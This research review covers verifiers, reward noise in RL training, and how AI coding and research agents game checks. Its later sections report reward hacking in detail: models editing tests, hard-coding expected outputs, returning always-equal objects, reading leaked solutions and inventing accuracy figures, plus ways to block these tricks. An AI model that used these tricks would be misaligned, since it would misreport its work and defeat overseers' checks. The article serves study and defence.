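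The improvement depended on the detailed procedure. On somewhat larger problems, a prompt that contained the procedure and the domain's rules raised the success rate from 55.7% to 79.5%. A prompt with only an instruction to evaluate the plan carefully raised it from 56.1% to 57.5%. Some earlier failures may therefore have been due as much to the prompts as to the models.

The validator adds more than the small difference between 89.3% and 91.5%, because it also identifies which problems the system has failed to solve. With self-critique, the most common error was passing a wrong plan, so the model had presumably marked many of the remaining wrong plans as correct.

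Training can also help. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models trained to check solutions became much more accurate at judging their own work and could also judge other models' work. Kambhampati and colleagues had already accepted in a footnote that models might learn to verify plans if no guarantee is required. The remaining disagreement is therefore narrower than their slogan suggests. Models can become good checkers, but a high success rate on past plans doesn't guarantee that the next verdict will be correct.

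Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested small open-weight models on eight planning skills. Larger model size and longer reasoning made the models better at judging whether an action is possible or a plan works, but little better at judging whether a state can be reached at all. This may be why models find it so hard to recognise impossible goals.

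Models that are better at solving problems aren't necessarily better at judging their own answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics and Sudoku. They measured the gain from checking as the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the solver's overall accuracy. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker in a different model family. Better solvers were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Self-checking may have helped least partly because recent reasoning models already check themselves while they work, leaving little for another check to find. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the solutions from the Qwen3 family.

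*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) compared agents that act step by step with and without a critic. The critic, a separate call to the same model, reviewed every action before execution. An action with an unmet precondition ended the attempt, which happened in 67% of attempts without the critic and 66% with it. The critic also used up the agents' limited number of steps, so 15.0% of attempts ran out of steps, compared with 0.6% without it.

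The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and their smaller versions, all older models without special training in reasoning, so current ones may do better. But the critic was also limited by its design. It saw only what the agent had seen and couldn't inspect the current state, so it had no new information to correct a false belief. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend a validator that intercepts impossible actions before they take effect. The agent would then receive an error message and could try something else, but the researchers haven't tested whether these agents would recover.

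## Selecting outputs and training models with an imperfect check

A planning loop can keep asking a model for plans until VAL accepts one, because VAL never accepts a plan that breaks the domain model. A test suite, however, accepts some wrong programs, and the share of accepted programs that are wrong depends on the model that wrote them as well as on the tests.

Suppose a fraction p of a model's attempts at a task is correct. The check accepts every correct attempt, and it accepts wrong ones at rate f. Then p of all attempts are correct and accepted, while (1 − p)f are wrong and accepted, so the share of accepted outputs that is correct is

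p / (p + (1 − p)f).

With f = 5%, this share is 97% for a model that is right 60% of the time, but only 51% for a model that is right 5% of the time. The weaker model makes 19 wrong attempts for every correct one, and the check accepts 5% of those 19, or almost one.

False rejects lower the share too. If the check accepts only a fraction τ of correct attempts, τp replaces p in both places. With τ = 20%, the two figures fall to 86% and 17%. Such a low τ is realistic for model-written tests. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), model-written test suites accepted only 4% to 44% of correct solutions, although almost everything they accepted was correct, so f must have been very low. Discarding suites that rejected known correct solutions cut false rejects to 5% or less but left fewer suites.

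### Retrying until something passes

Another attempt gives the check another output to judge, but it changes neither p nor f. Retrying therefore can't raise the accuracy of accepted outputs, as Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, pointed out early for language models. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the exact chance that a pipeline returns a correct output after N attempts, if it picks at random among those that pass:

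(τp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = τp + (1 − p)f.

Here s is the chance that a single attempt passes, and τp / s is the accuracy of accepted outputs. The rest of the expression is the chance that at least one attempt passes, and only this part grows with N. For the weaker model above, with τ = 1, the outcomes are as follows.

| Attempts | Returns a correct output | Returns a wrong output | Returns nothing |
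|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 10 | 33% | 31% | 36% |
| 50 | 51% | 48% | 1% |

After 50 attempts, the model has a 92% chance of having written at least one correct program, but the pipeline returns a correct one only 51% of the time. Generating more attempts after one passes doesn't help, because the check gives every passing output the same result.

The formula treats all tasks as equally hard. When difficulty varies, programs that first pass on later attempts are more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with values they observed for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. The model's success rate is 87% on 58% of the tasks and 13% on the rest, and the tests accept a quarter of its wrong programs. Of the programs that pass on the first attempt, 16% are wrong. The share rises to 42% for those that first pass on the second attempt and 58% for those that first pass on the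 third, because most of the easy tasks already have a passing program by then.

The same pattern appears in real outputs. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had three mathematicians recheck Qwen3-8B answers that an answer-matching program had accepted, 100 from each of three groups. The mathematicians judged 28% to be false passes when the model had needed up to two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. They probably also counted correct answers with faulty reasoning as false passes, since a final answer that matches the reference is seldom wrong. Two AI models used as judges found much lower rates, but these also rose with the number of attempts.

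The best number of attempts depends on how much harm a false pass does. Stroebl and colleagues generated 200 programs for each HumanEval task, checked them with the original tests, and used EvalPlus's larger test suite to judge which were correct. If a false pass does four times as much harm as a correct program does good, five or fewer attempts were best for all four Llama models they plotted, even when computing was free. If the harm is greater still, the best number can be zero. Some weak models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o with any number of retries, because their accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's unfiltered ones.

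On HumanEval, Iyengar found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from the small model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. He presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, who had found that weaker models produce more false passes. The results look contradictory but are compatible, because Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that are accepted, while Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of accepted programs that are wrong. If the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, Iyengar's rates imply that 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, but only 3% of the strong one's. A strong model makes fewer mistakes, but they are presumably subtler. The rate f therefore depends on the model as well as the test suite, and a team that changes models has to measure it again.

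Better tests raise the limit on what selection and training can achieve. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) examined 216 repairs that passed LiveCodeBench's tests but differed from the reference solution, and only four (1.85%) were wrong. Ma and colleagues found far more errors among programs that had passed the same benchmark's tests. The difference may arise because repairing a nearly correct program leaves less room for error than writing a new one, or because reviewers overlooked faults that further tests would have exposed.

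A false reject normally leads only to another attempt, but it does more harm when no attempts remain or when the new output replaces a correct one. Iyengar used a model to filter an agent's repairs on SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per task, filtering lowered the share of resolved tasks from 32.5% to 25.1%.

*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) studies a system in which a detector flags suspicious answers and the model replaces them by trying those questions again. Let π be the share of flagged answers that are wrong, R the chance that a retry repairs a wrong answer, and D the chance that it spoils a correct one. Retrying raises expected accuracy only if πR is greater than (1 − π)D, or equivalently if π exceeds D / (R + D). In the experiment, this threshold was as high as 85.9%, mainly because retries repaired only about 12% of the wrong answers. The detector's π was 87.6%, but no retry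 policy significantly improved accuracy.

An audit of a suite's faults should separate false passes from false rejects, because repeated attempts can get around many false rejects but give each false pass more chances to occur. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports an audit that found 28 defects in the checkers of one suite of programming tasks. Of these, 24 caused false rejects and 2 caused false passes.

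### Turning verdicts into training

The simplest way to train with a check is to collect outputs that pass and have the model imitate them. The model then also learns to imitate any wrong outputs that pass. A stricter check removes more wrong outputs but also discards correct ones. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025), filtering the training programs with two generated tests instead of one raised the trained model's score by 3 points, but filtering with more than two lowered it. The filter favoured simple solutions, and models trained on harder problems did better even when the solutions had not been strictly checked.

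Reinforcement learning uses the verdict directly. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, the model attempts each problem several times. Each attempt i receives a reward rᵢ, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the method calculates its *advantage*:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts pass, those two each have an advantage of about +1.7 and the other six each have about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the rewards don't change the model.

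### Random errors mostly slow learning

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) deliberately corrupted these rewards in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. With probability q, they swapped passes and failures across a whole group of attempts. They then measured the trained model's average test score on 90 other problems, using the correct test results.

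Training with correct rewards raised the score from 0.487 to 0.890. With q up to 20%, the average loss was less than 1 point, and at 30% it was about 2 points. At 40% and above, the score dropped sharply. The estimates are uncertain, since the confidence interval at 20% ran from a 2.9-point loss to a 1.8-point gain.

The model can learn from such rewards because the errors partly cancel. Inverting a group's results reverses the sign of every advantage, so the average advantage is

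(1 − q)A + q(−A) = (1 − 2q)A.

At q = 20%, the signal is 60% as strong as before but still points in the right direction. At 50% it disappears. The corruption didn't affect the experiment's small penalty for badly formatted answers. Errors in single attempts did more damage than errors in whole groups. When the researchers inverted all the results for 10% of individual attempts, the best score averaged 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups, although the lower figure comes from only two runs.

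Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so a program whose reward was wrong in one round would probably have received the right reward in the next. The experiment is good evidence about errors like those of an unreliable test machine, but it can't show what happens when a checker misses the same fault every time. In another run, a small 4-billion-parameter model acted as the judge by predicting the test results, and its errors did depend on the program. The trained model's true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's rewards kept rising.

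### Errors that follow a pattern

Mechanical checkers usually make systematic errors, because a bug in a rule affects every output that meets certain conditions. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tested three deliberately faulty checkers. One accepted a mathematical solution if the right number appeared anywhere before the final answer. It passed 83% of the wrong cases, while a strict version passed none. The researchers generated the cases to look for such faults, so the 83% isn't an error rate for ordinary outputs.

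In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied how patterned errors affect training. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always compute the right answer, and planted a different fault in the checker for each run. With a faultless checker, both models went from about 20% correct answers to about 90%.

| Planted fault | Effect on the true success rate |
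|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts anything that contains "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts anything that contains "python" | Falls to almost zero |

False rejections that followed a pattern did little lasting harm because the models could avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

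False passes were worse because training made them more common. When the checker accepted answers close to the correct one, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100% by about step 50 of 500. Almost every attempt then received the same reward, so the advantages vanished and learning stalled. The keywords "Certainly" and "python" had different effects because of the habits the model learned with them. A model that begins with "Certainly" can still do the sum properly, but the model that learned to write "python" produced code-like text and made up the result of running it.

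The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that the checker accepted, so that it accepted wrong answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This made false passes rarer at the start but led to worse results, probably because the rewards now pushed the model in one direction. Using a faultless checker on every tenth step largely prevented the early plateau, but they had to use it on every second step to prevent the collapse.

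Because the faults were artificial and the task was simple, the researchers could track the true error rate throughout. The experiment shows that patterned false passes can ruin training, but not how often the faults in real test suites do so.

### Correlated errors within a group

GRPO compares each attempt with the average of its group, and one might expect the average to dilute occasional checking errors. It does so only if the errors are fairly independent. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, a study from September, examined 24,998 groups of eight answers by Qwen2.5-1.5B to mathematics problems. The correlation between checking errors within a group was 0.53. By the formula used earlier for correlated tests, eight attempts then carry as much information about the checker's errors as

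8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7

independent ones. A likely reason is that answers to the same problem tend to have the same form. A checker that can't recognise equivalent square roots will misjudge several of them at once. The correlation was 0.69 for answers with square roots and 0.47 for fractions, but almost zero for answers that differed only in how they wrote a unit.

Problem difficulty could also produce some of this correlation. If the checker errs often on hard problems and rarely on easy ones, its errors cluster by problem even when they are independent within each problem. Xin acknowledges this but doesn't separate the two causes. Xin also doesn't explain how checking errors were identified for this calculation, which doesn't use the human-labelled answers. Xin didn't train a model, so the result describes the rewards a model would receive but not what it would learn from them.

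Errors that are correlated within a group of attempts can do less damage than errors in single attempts, as they did in Plesner and colleagues' main experiment, where the correlation was perfect. If a checker wrongly rejects eight correct answers to one problem, all the advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem but isn't misled either. The checker in Egashira and colleagues' experiment did harm training, because it rewarded the same kind of wrong answer on every problem.

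### Faults move to where the check can't see them

Most checks, even those without bugs, cover only some kinds of fault. If a type checker provides the reward, an output with a wrong formula earns as much as a correct one, so nothing discourages the error. The following invented counts for 1,000 outputs show what can happen.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with a detectable fault | 80 | 5 |
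| Outputs with an undetectable fault | 20 | 40 |
| Correct outputs | 900 | 955 |
| Rejected outputs | 8% | 0.5% |
| Faulty share of accepted outputs | 2.2% | 4.0% |
| Share of faulty outputs that the check accepts | 20% | 89% |

The model has improved, since its faulty outputs have fallen from 100 to 45. But the accepted outputs now include 40 faulty ones among 995, up from 20 among 920. Someone who looked only at the rejection rate, which fell from 8% to 0.5%, would miss this increase.

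Training raises the share of accepted outputs that are faulty when the model learns to replace detectable faults with undetectable ones. For example, it might fix a type error by substituting a wrong value of the right type. In the table, 75 detectable faults have disappeared and 20 undetectable ones have appeared. If training had instead replaced the rejected outputs with the mixture that already passed, 2.2% of accepted outputs would still be faulty, just as retrying leaves their accuracy unchanged. Training can also reduce both kinds of fault, if learning to avoid one helps the model avoid the other.

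The closest measurement of such a shift is the rise in false passes that Egashira and colleagues found, which corresponds to the last row of the table. In a more realistic setting, Yan and colleagues found that models rewarded only for syntax and verification learned to write Dafny specifications with conditions that were easy to prove. This suggests a similar shift, but their work compares training with and without a reward for strong specifications and doesn't count the same model's faults before and after training.

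Neither experiment counts faults by class before and after training against an ordinary compiler or test suite. A team could do this by randomly sampling accepted outputs from both versions of a model and judging them by some means other than the check used in training. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2.2% to 4.0%, the team would need about 1,400 accepted outputs from each version.

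## How models pass checks without doing the task

*Gaming a check* means passing it without doing the task it was meant to confirm. Training against a faulty check can make such false passes more common, even if the model only repeats whatever earned a reward. A model can also work out during a task what the check will accept, and write for the check instead of the user. Any part of a check can be exploited. The specification may leave something out, the model may know the expected values, the comparison program may be easy to fool, or the model may have access to the surrounding files and machine.

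### Gaps in the specification

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks. The reference solutions range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents saw a description and a set of tests, each of which covered one feature. Held-out tests then combined the same features. For a database, one visible test joins two tables and another groups rows, while a held-out test does both in one query. The description required such combinations, and the reference solution passed both sets of tests. The measure is

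gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed.

The agents passed almost all the visible tests. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. The agent had written separate code for each feature, so the grouping code couldn't find columns that the joining code had added.

The worst gaps grew with the size of the program. At the 90th percentile, the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code, although size was a weak predictor for any single run (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000.

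Zhao and colleagues call the gap a measure of reward hacking, the usual name for gaming among researchers who train models. That label is too broad, because an agent that honestly tries to build a database and fails also has a gap. They acknowledge that the database agent wasn't cheating deliberately, and they found few deliberate exploits when they inspected programs by hand. Weaker models also had larger gaps, as you would expect if the main cause were lack of skill.

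Adding combined tests to the visible set cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9 but increased it by 25 points on a C compiler. The database agents apparently could combine the features once a test required it, while the compiler agents struggled to satisfy all the tests at once. The gap shows how far a visible test suite overstates a program's quality.

### Known expected values

One of the few deliberate exploits was also on the C compiler task. OpenAI's agent Codex wrote a 2,900-line table that recognised each visible test program and returned a stored result. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. But the search program that ran the agent kept whichever version passed more visible tests, so it chose the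 table. (On average, this search program gave Codex its best held-out results, so it doesn't usually do such harm.)

Expected values can also leak through data. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, asked seven agents to build prediction models and improve their scores on a public test set. A second test set stayed hidden. In one task, each row of data belongs to an entity, such as a user, and the value to predict is

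y = β·x + b + noise.

Here x is a list of 50 measurements, β·x is the part of y that the measurements can predict, and b is a fixed offset for each entity, unrelated to the measurements. The same entities appear in the training data and the public test set, so an agent can estimate b from an entity's earlier values. All the entities in the hidden set are new, so this lookup doesn't work there.

Another task had near-copies of the public test rows in its training data. In the last task, the labels were coin flips, so no method could reliably score above 50% without cheating.

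Two language models judged each run from the agent's code, its logs and its scores on both test sets. On average, they classified 57.1% of the runs as gaming. The rate was 82.5% for the task with entities, 72.5% for near-copies and 16.3% for coin flips. Among agents, it ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, though more than half of Kimi's runs recorded no experiments. In half of all runs, the prompt included a warning against such shortcuts, which lowered the average rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell the most, from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3 points.

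The 57.1% includes some behavior that many people wouldn't call cheating. The judges were told to count a solution as gaming even if it came from "ordinary optimization" towards a faulty measure, with no intent to exploit anything. Using a customer's past values is also sensible when the same customers will return, and in the runs without the warning, the agents weren't told that these customers wouldn't return. The 54.0% from the runs with the warning is therefore better evidence that agents take shortcuts they have reason to think are wrong.

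### The decision procedure

Some checks combine exact rules with a model's judgement. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a simulated phone with email, a calendar and other apps. Its checker compares every action that changes something on the phone with a reference action. It compares identifiers exactly, for example to confirm that the agent replied to the right email, and uses a language model to judge free text. On 450 runs labelled by people, 99% of those the checker accepted were correct, compared with 53% of those accepted by a model that judged everything by itself.

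When Froger and colleagues used an initial version of the checker as a reward in training, the agent learned to exploit it on search tasks, where the agent only has to look something up and tell the user the answer. The message to the user is the only action to compare in these tasks, so the verdict depends almost entirely on the model judge. The agent filled its messages with increasingly complex text that looked like code and contained no answer, and the judge accepted them. In later experiments, an extra check on the style of the message stopped this.

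The exact comparisons hadn't failed, but on these tasks they had almost nothing to compare.

A program verifier contains no AI model that could be misled, but it can be told to accept a statement without proof. Programmers use such assumptions legitimately while they prove a large program in stages. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models to write programs and prove that they met a fixed specification, with rewards that depended on the verifier. They identify two ways for a model to earn the reward without doing the task. It can change the specification so that there is less to prove, or it can assume what it was supposed to prove.

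Their training system therefore audits every submission. One part of the audit compares the specification with the original and rejects any difference. The other looks for assumptions, axioms, unfinished proofs and instructions that exclude code from verification. The rewards are set so that a model does worse by being dishonest.

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, original specification | 2 to 3 |
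| Incomplete but honest proof | 0 to 1 |
| Proof of a changed specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Proof that assumes its conclusion | −2 or less |

The specification comparison is hard to evade because it doesn't depend on predicting how a model might change the text. The search for assumptions is weaker because it only catches constructs on a list. An unlisted construct with the same effect would get through, much as the bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would have passed a script that looked for only one axiom name. Training gives a model thousands of chances to find such a construct and a large reward for finding one.

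In a published log, a model had to write a function that calls another function, which doesn't accept an empty collection. The model's reasoning includes the idea of adding a precondition to rule out empty collections, and more than one reminder that it wasn't allowed to change the function's signature. The model then wrote code to handle the empty case instead of making the forbidden change to the specification.

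### The environment

A model with access to the machine that runs a check may be able to alter the check or find the correct answers it uses. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 once altered the function that a scoring program used to measure time.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted opportunities to cheat in 21 text games, such as Wordle. While playing, the agents could use a simulated file system, which in some games contained the solution or the game's source code, which had a bug. In two-player games, the agent could read the opponent's instructions there and use another file to add to what the opponent was told. Because the researchers had planted every opportunity, a simple program could record each use of one without a judge.

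Twelve models each played every game in runs of three. On average, they exploited the bug in 34.8% of runs, read the opponent's instructions in 17.5%, opened the solution in 12.7% and tampered with the opponent's instructions in 3.8%. In a separate experiment with Wordle, three of the models played ten games in a row and remembered the earlier ones. They often took several games to find the solution file, but a model that had used it once almost always used it again.

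### Tests that contradict the task

Most measurements of gaming require someone to separate gamed passes from honest ones. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) largely avoid this by making honest passes impossible. They had a model alter the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the task descriptions. In the *one-off* version, a single expected value is wrong. For example, the description implies that a function should return 2, but the test requires 3. The *conflicting* version keeps the correct test and adds another that requires a different result for the same input.

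The benchmark has 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, each in both versions. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded any altered test that passed with the original repair or with no repair. The main prompt told models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so a model that obeyed would score 0%.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, compared with 50% of the conflicting tasks for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. More capable models generally passed more often, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 gamed the tests less than the older Sonnet 3.7. All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Rates also varied widely by kind of task. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, which are self-contained contest problems.

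The models used four methods. They edited the tests, wrote code for the exact case being tested, kept records between calls so that the same input could give different results, or returned objects that counted as equal to whatever the test compared them with. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their gamed passes. GPT-5 and o3 varied more, using each method more than 14% of the time.

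On the contest problems, GPT-5 passed as many as 92% of the conflicting tasks with looser instructions and 1% with the strict prompt. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The stricter wording made no significant difference to scores on the original problems. On SWE-bench, the wording mattered less than whether the model had a way to stop.

| Conflicting SWE-bench tasks passed | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
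|---|---|---|---|
| Looser prompt | 66% | – | 55% |
| Strict prompt | 54% | 49% | 50% |
| Strict prompt and a way to stop | 9% | 12% | Much smaller drop |

The strict prompt already told models to stop if a test was wrong, but when a model stopped in the main experiment, the system reported that the submission had failed and kept the model working until it ran out of turns. For the last row, the model could end the attempt by sending a message that asked for human help. Much of the gaming by OpenAI's models therefore seems to depend on the models having no other way to finish.

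Hiding the tests reduced the rate of gaming to nearly zero but also lowered success on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved most of the legitimate successes. This worked well with Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly edited tests, but it doesn't prevent the other three methods of gaming. Allowing repeated submissions with feedback raised the average rate of gaming from 33% to 38% and success on the original tasks from 80% to 83%.

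Zhong and colleagues treat every pass as cheating, which is slightly too strong. When models couldn't see the tests, the few that passed had mostly written code general enough to handle unexpected requirements. It's hard to call that an exploit of a test the model never saw, though it may be bad programming.

### From planted shortcuts to ordinary use

These rates don't show how often a model games its checks in everyday work, because most everyday tasks don't contain a planted shortcut. Roughly,

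share of tasks gamed = share with a usable shortcut × share of those in which the model takes it.

Experiments with planted shortcuts estimate only the last factor. If 5% of a team's tasks had a usable shortcut and its agents took 57% of them, they would game about 3% of all tasks. (The 5% is invented, and nobody seems to have a good figure for it.)

Prasad and colleagues call their rate a lower bound on how often agents will take available shortcuts, but their own preliminary experiments make this doubtful. They first ran an existing system for automated research, in which agents improve the training of a small language model. None of the five agents cheated, even when told that a funding demonstration depended on the results. In another system, agents tuned a small model to do well on a benchmark. When the researchers removed four rules that forbade particular cheats, agents cheated in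 four of five runs, sometimes by training on the test questions. The samples are small, but the setting seems to matter at least as much as the agent.

The same model can also use one kind of shortcut often and another rarely, so a low score on one is poor evidence about the other. In the text games, GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of runs but opened the hidden solution in only 10%. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited the bug in only 8% of runs but tampered with its opponent's instructions in 31.4%, while most of the other models never tampered with them.

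The effect of difficulty on cheating also varies between studies. Roth and colleagues found more cheating in harder games, whereas Zhong and colleagues, using ImpossibleBench, found more on tasks whose original versions were easier. An honest win is less likely in a harder game, so cheating becomes more attractive. In ImpossibleBench, the model cannot pass honestly however easy the task is, and a harder task may leave it less time to find a way to cheat.

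Models also cheat on unaltered tasks. Zhong and colleagues had a model look for cheating in successful runs on the original benchmarks, then read some of the runs it had flagged. In most of the runs they read, the model had cheated by editing tests or writing special code to pass them. Even without deliberate alteration, benchmarks like SWE-bench regularly include tests that a model can't pass by following the description alone. In OpenAI's audit of difficult SWE-bench problems, more than a third had tests that required details a correct solution didn't need.

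### Gaming or honest misunderstanding

A wrong program is unacceptable whether the model cheated or misread the task, but the remedy depends on which happened. Clearer instructions may fix a misunderstanding, but they won't stop a model that understood the task and cheated anyway.

It can be hard to tell whether a model has gamed a test. In one of the altered Django tasks, the model had to replace the web framework's outdated names for two database settings with the current ones. The altered test required the old name to take priority if a user supplied both. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and justified it as backward compatibility, a respectable reason in software engineering. Zhong and colleagues couldn't determine whether the model had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task. Claude Opus 4, which they used as a monitor, accepted the explanation. Across SWE-bench tasks, their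 model monitors caught only 42% to 65% of the gamed passes, compared with 86% to 89% on contest problems.

Passing a conflicting task is clearer evidence of cheating than passing a one-off task, because no ordinary function can return two different results for the same input. A single odd expected value can look like a requirement missing from the description, and an ordinary function can satisfy it. GPT-5's rate was 22 points higher on the one-off version, and some of that difference may come from misunderstanding. But OpenAI's models passed most of the one-off tasks by writing special code for the tested case, which the prompt discouraged.

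An agent's own words can help show whether it gamed a check deliberately. Prasad and colleagues had a model read the runs that both judges had classified as gaming. For six of the seven agents, at least 88% of these runs contained signs that the agent had recognised the shortcut. But an agent can recognise a shortcut without knowing that it's wrong. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its runs and explicitly questioned whether it was valid in only 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7%. The runs in which an agent doubted its method and submitted the result anyway are the clearest evidence of deliberate gaming.

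Mechanical detection shows what an agent did more reliably than why it did it. The program that monitored the text games recorded a hack whenever an agent opened the hidden solution, even if the agent was only looking through the folders. The audit in the verified-code experiment has the same limitation. In one run, a model's reasoning ended up in the program it submitted, and the audit rejected the program for changing the specification. The model gained nothing from the change because the program no longer compiled.

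Rewording the instruction and running the task again is a more direct test of whether a model misunderstood. GPT-5's pass rate on contest problems fell from 92% to 1% under a strict prompt, which suggests that it had mistaken passing the tests for the goal and could follow the real goal once the prompt made it clear. Misunderstanding is a weaker explanation for o3, which still passed 33% of the tasks under the same prompt. It is weaker still for the text games, where some hacking continued after the prompt explicitly forbade it.

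The stubs that Claude wrote during the Bun port are harder to classify, because Sumner had told it to get every module to compile, and the stubs did that. If the instruction had also required each function to keep working, Claude's response would have shown whether it had misunderstood the goal or chosen the easier option.

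## Protecting a check from the model it checks

Clearer instructions reduce gaming, but some models game a check even when the prompt forbids it. Pipeline operators can also limit what the model can read and change. Each limit blocks some ways of getting a false pass but has a drawback, usually extra work or more false rejects.

### Specifications and tests the model can't edit

A team that freezes the specification should store it where the model can read but not weaken it. Freezing also preserves mistakes, so someone other than the model has to own the specification, hear objections and approve corrections. That person has to judge each request, because approving all of them would leave the specification unprotected.

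Read-only test files prevent the model from deleting or rewriting a failing test, but someone else has to update the tests when a task legitimately changes what the program should do. They also don't protect the other software that tests depend on. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent has to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. The checker runs a standard program that lists the resolutions. One agent replaced that program with a script that printed the expected list, without changing any test.

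*BenchShield* (2026) compares six ways to isolate a check. Making files read-only removed only a third of the exposed cases in one category of weakness. The rest remained exposed through the software around the tests, a running service or the submitted work itself.

### Held-out tests and leaked answers

Held-out tests prevent a model from writing code that handles only the cases it knows, as Codex did with its table of compiler results. However, the model learns less from them, and a held-out test rejects correct work if it checks for an unstated requirement. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using model judges to look for such tests during training. Other checkers also reject correct work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports an audit of 150 failed runs. In 16 of them (10.7%), the evaluator had rejected correct work.

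Hiding the tests doesn't help if the model can find the solution. SWE-bench tasks use copies of real software repositories, and a copy's version history may include the later change that fixed the bug. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) had model judges audit 3,810 passing runs from 29 model-benchmark combinations. They call a pass unearned if the work doesn't solve the intended task, and count it as a violation only if the record shows that the agent knowingly used a shortcut relevant to the score.

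On the same 49 SWE-bench Pro tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 had violations on 24% and Claude Fable 5 on 73%. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 68%. The newest models had lower rates, with 11% for Fable 5.1 and none for GPT-6 Astra, mostly because fewer agents looked up solutions in the version history. But the researchers used existing runs with different network and history settings, so the newer models may have had less access.

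The judges' labels are also somewhat uncertain. Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs independently and agreed on 31. The judges' labels matched theirs on all 31, but those were presumably the easier cases.

Beam's developers removed the later history, which closes the main route. Agents can also download a published fix, so *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) blocked network access to original repositories and other package versions during training. Some tasks require looking things up, so a complete ban would make them impossible. For those tasks, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* recommends logging the sources the agent retrieves.

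### Recomputing the result in a separate container

A *container* packages a program with its own files and software and largely isolates it from the rest of the machine. When the model finishes, the pipeline can copy the expected output into a new container and recompute the result there. The model then can't alter the test runner or write a passing grade into a file, and a result it made up won't match the recomputed one.

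*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes an agent, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that had to train a prediction model and report its accuracy. The agent read the visible checker and found that it looked only for three numbers and a model file. The agent then submitted plausible invented numbers with an empty file, and the submission passed. Recomputing the accuracy on hidden data exposed the trick.

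In the *BenchShield* comparison, a separate environment had by far the largest effect, removing 82% to 95% of the exposed cases in four of seven categories. Blocking the network removed 2%, but nearly all the exploits in that collection were local, so this result is weak evidence about agents that download solutions.

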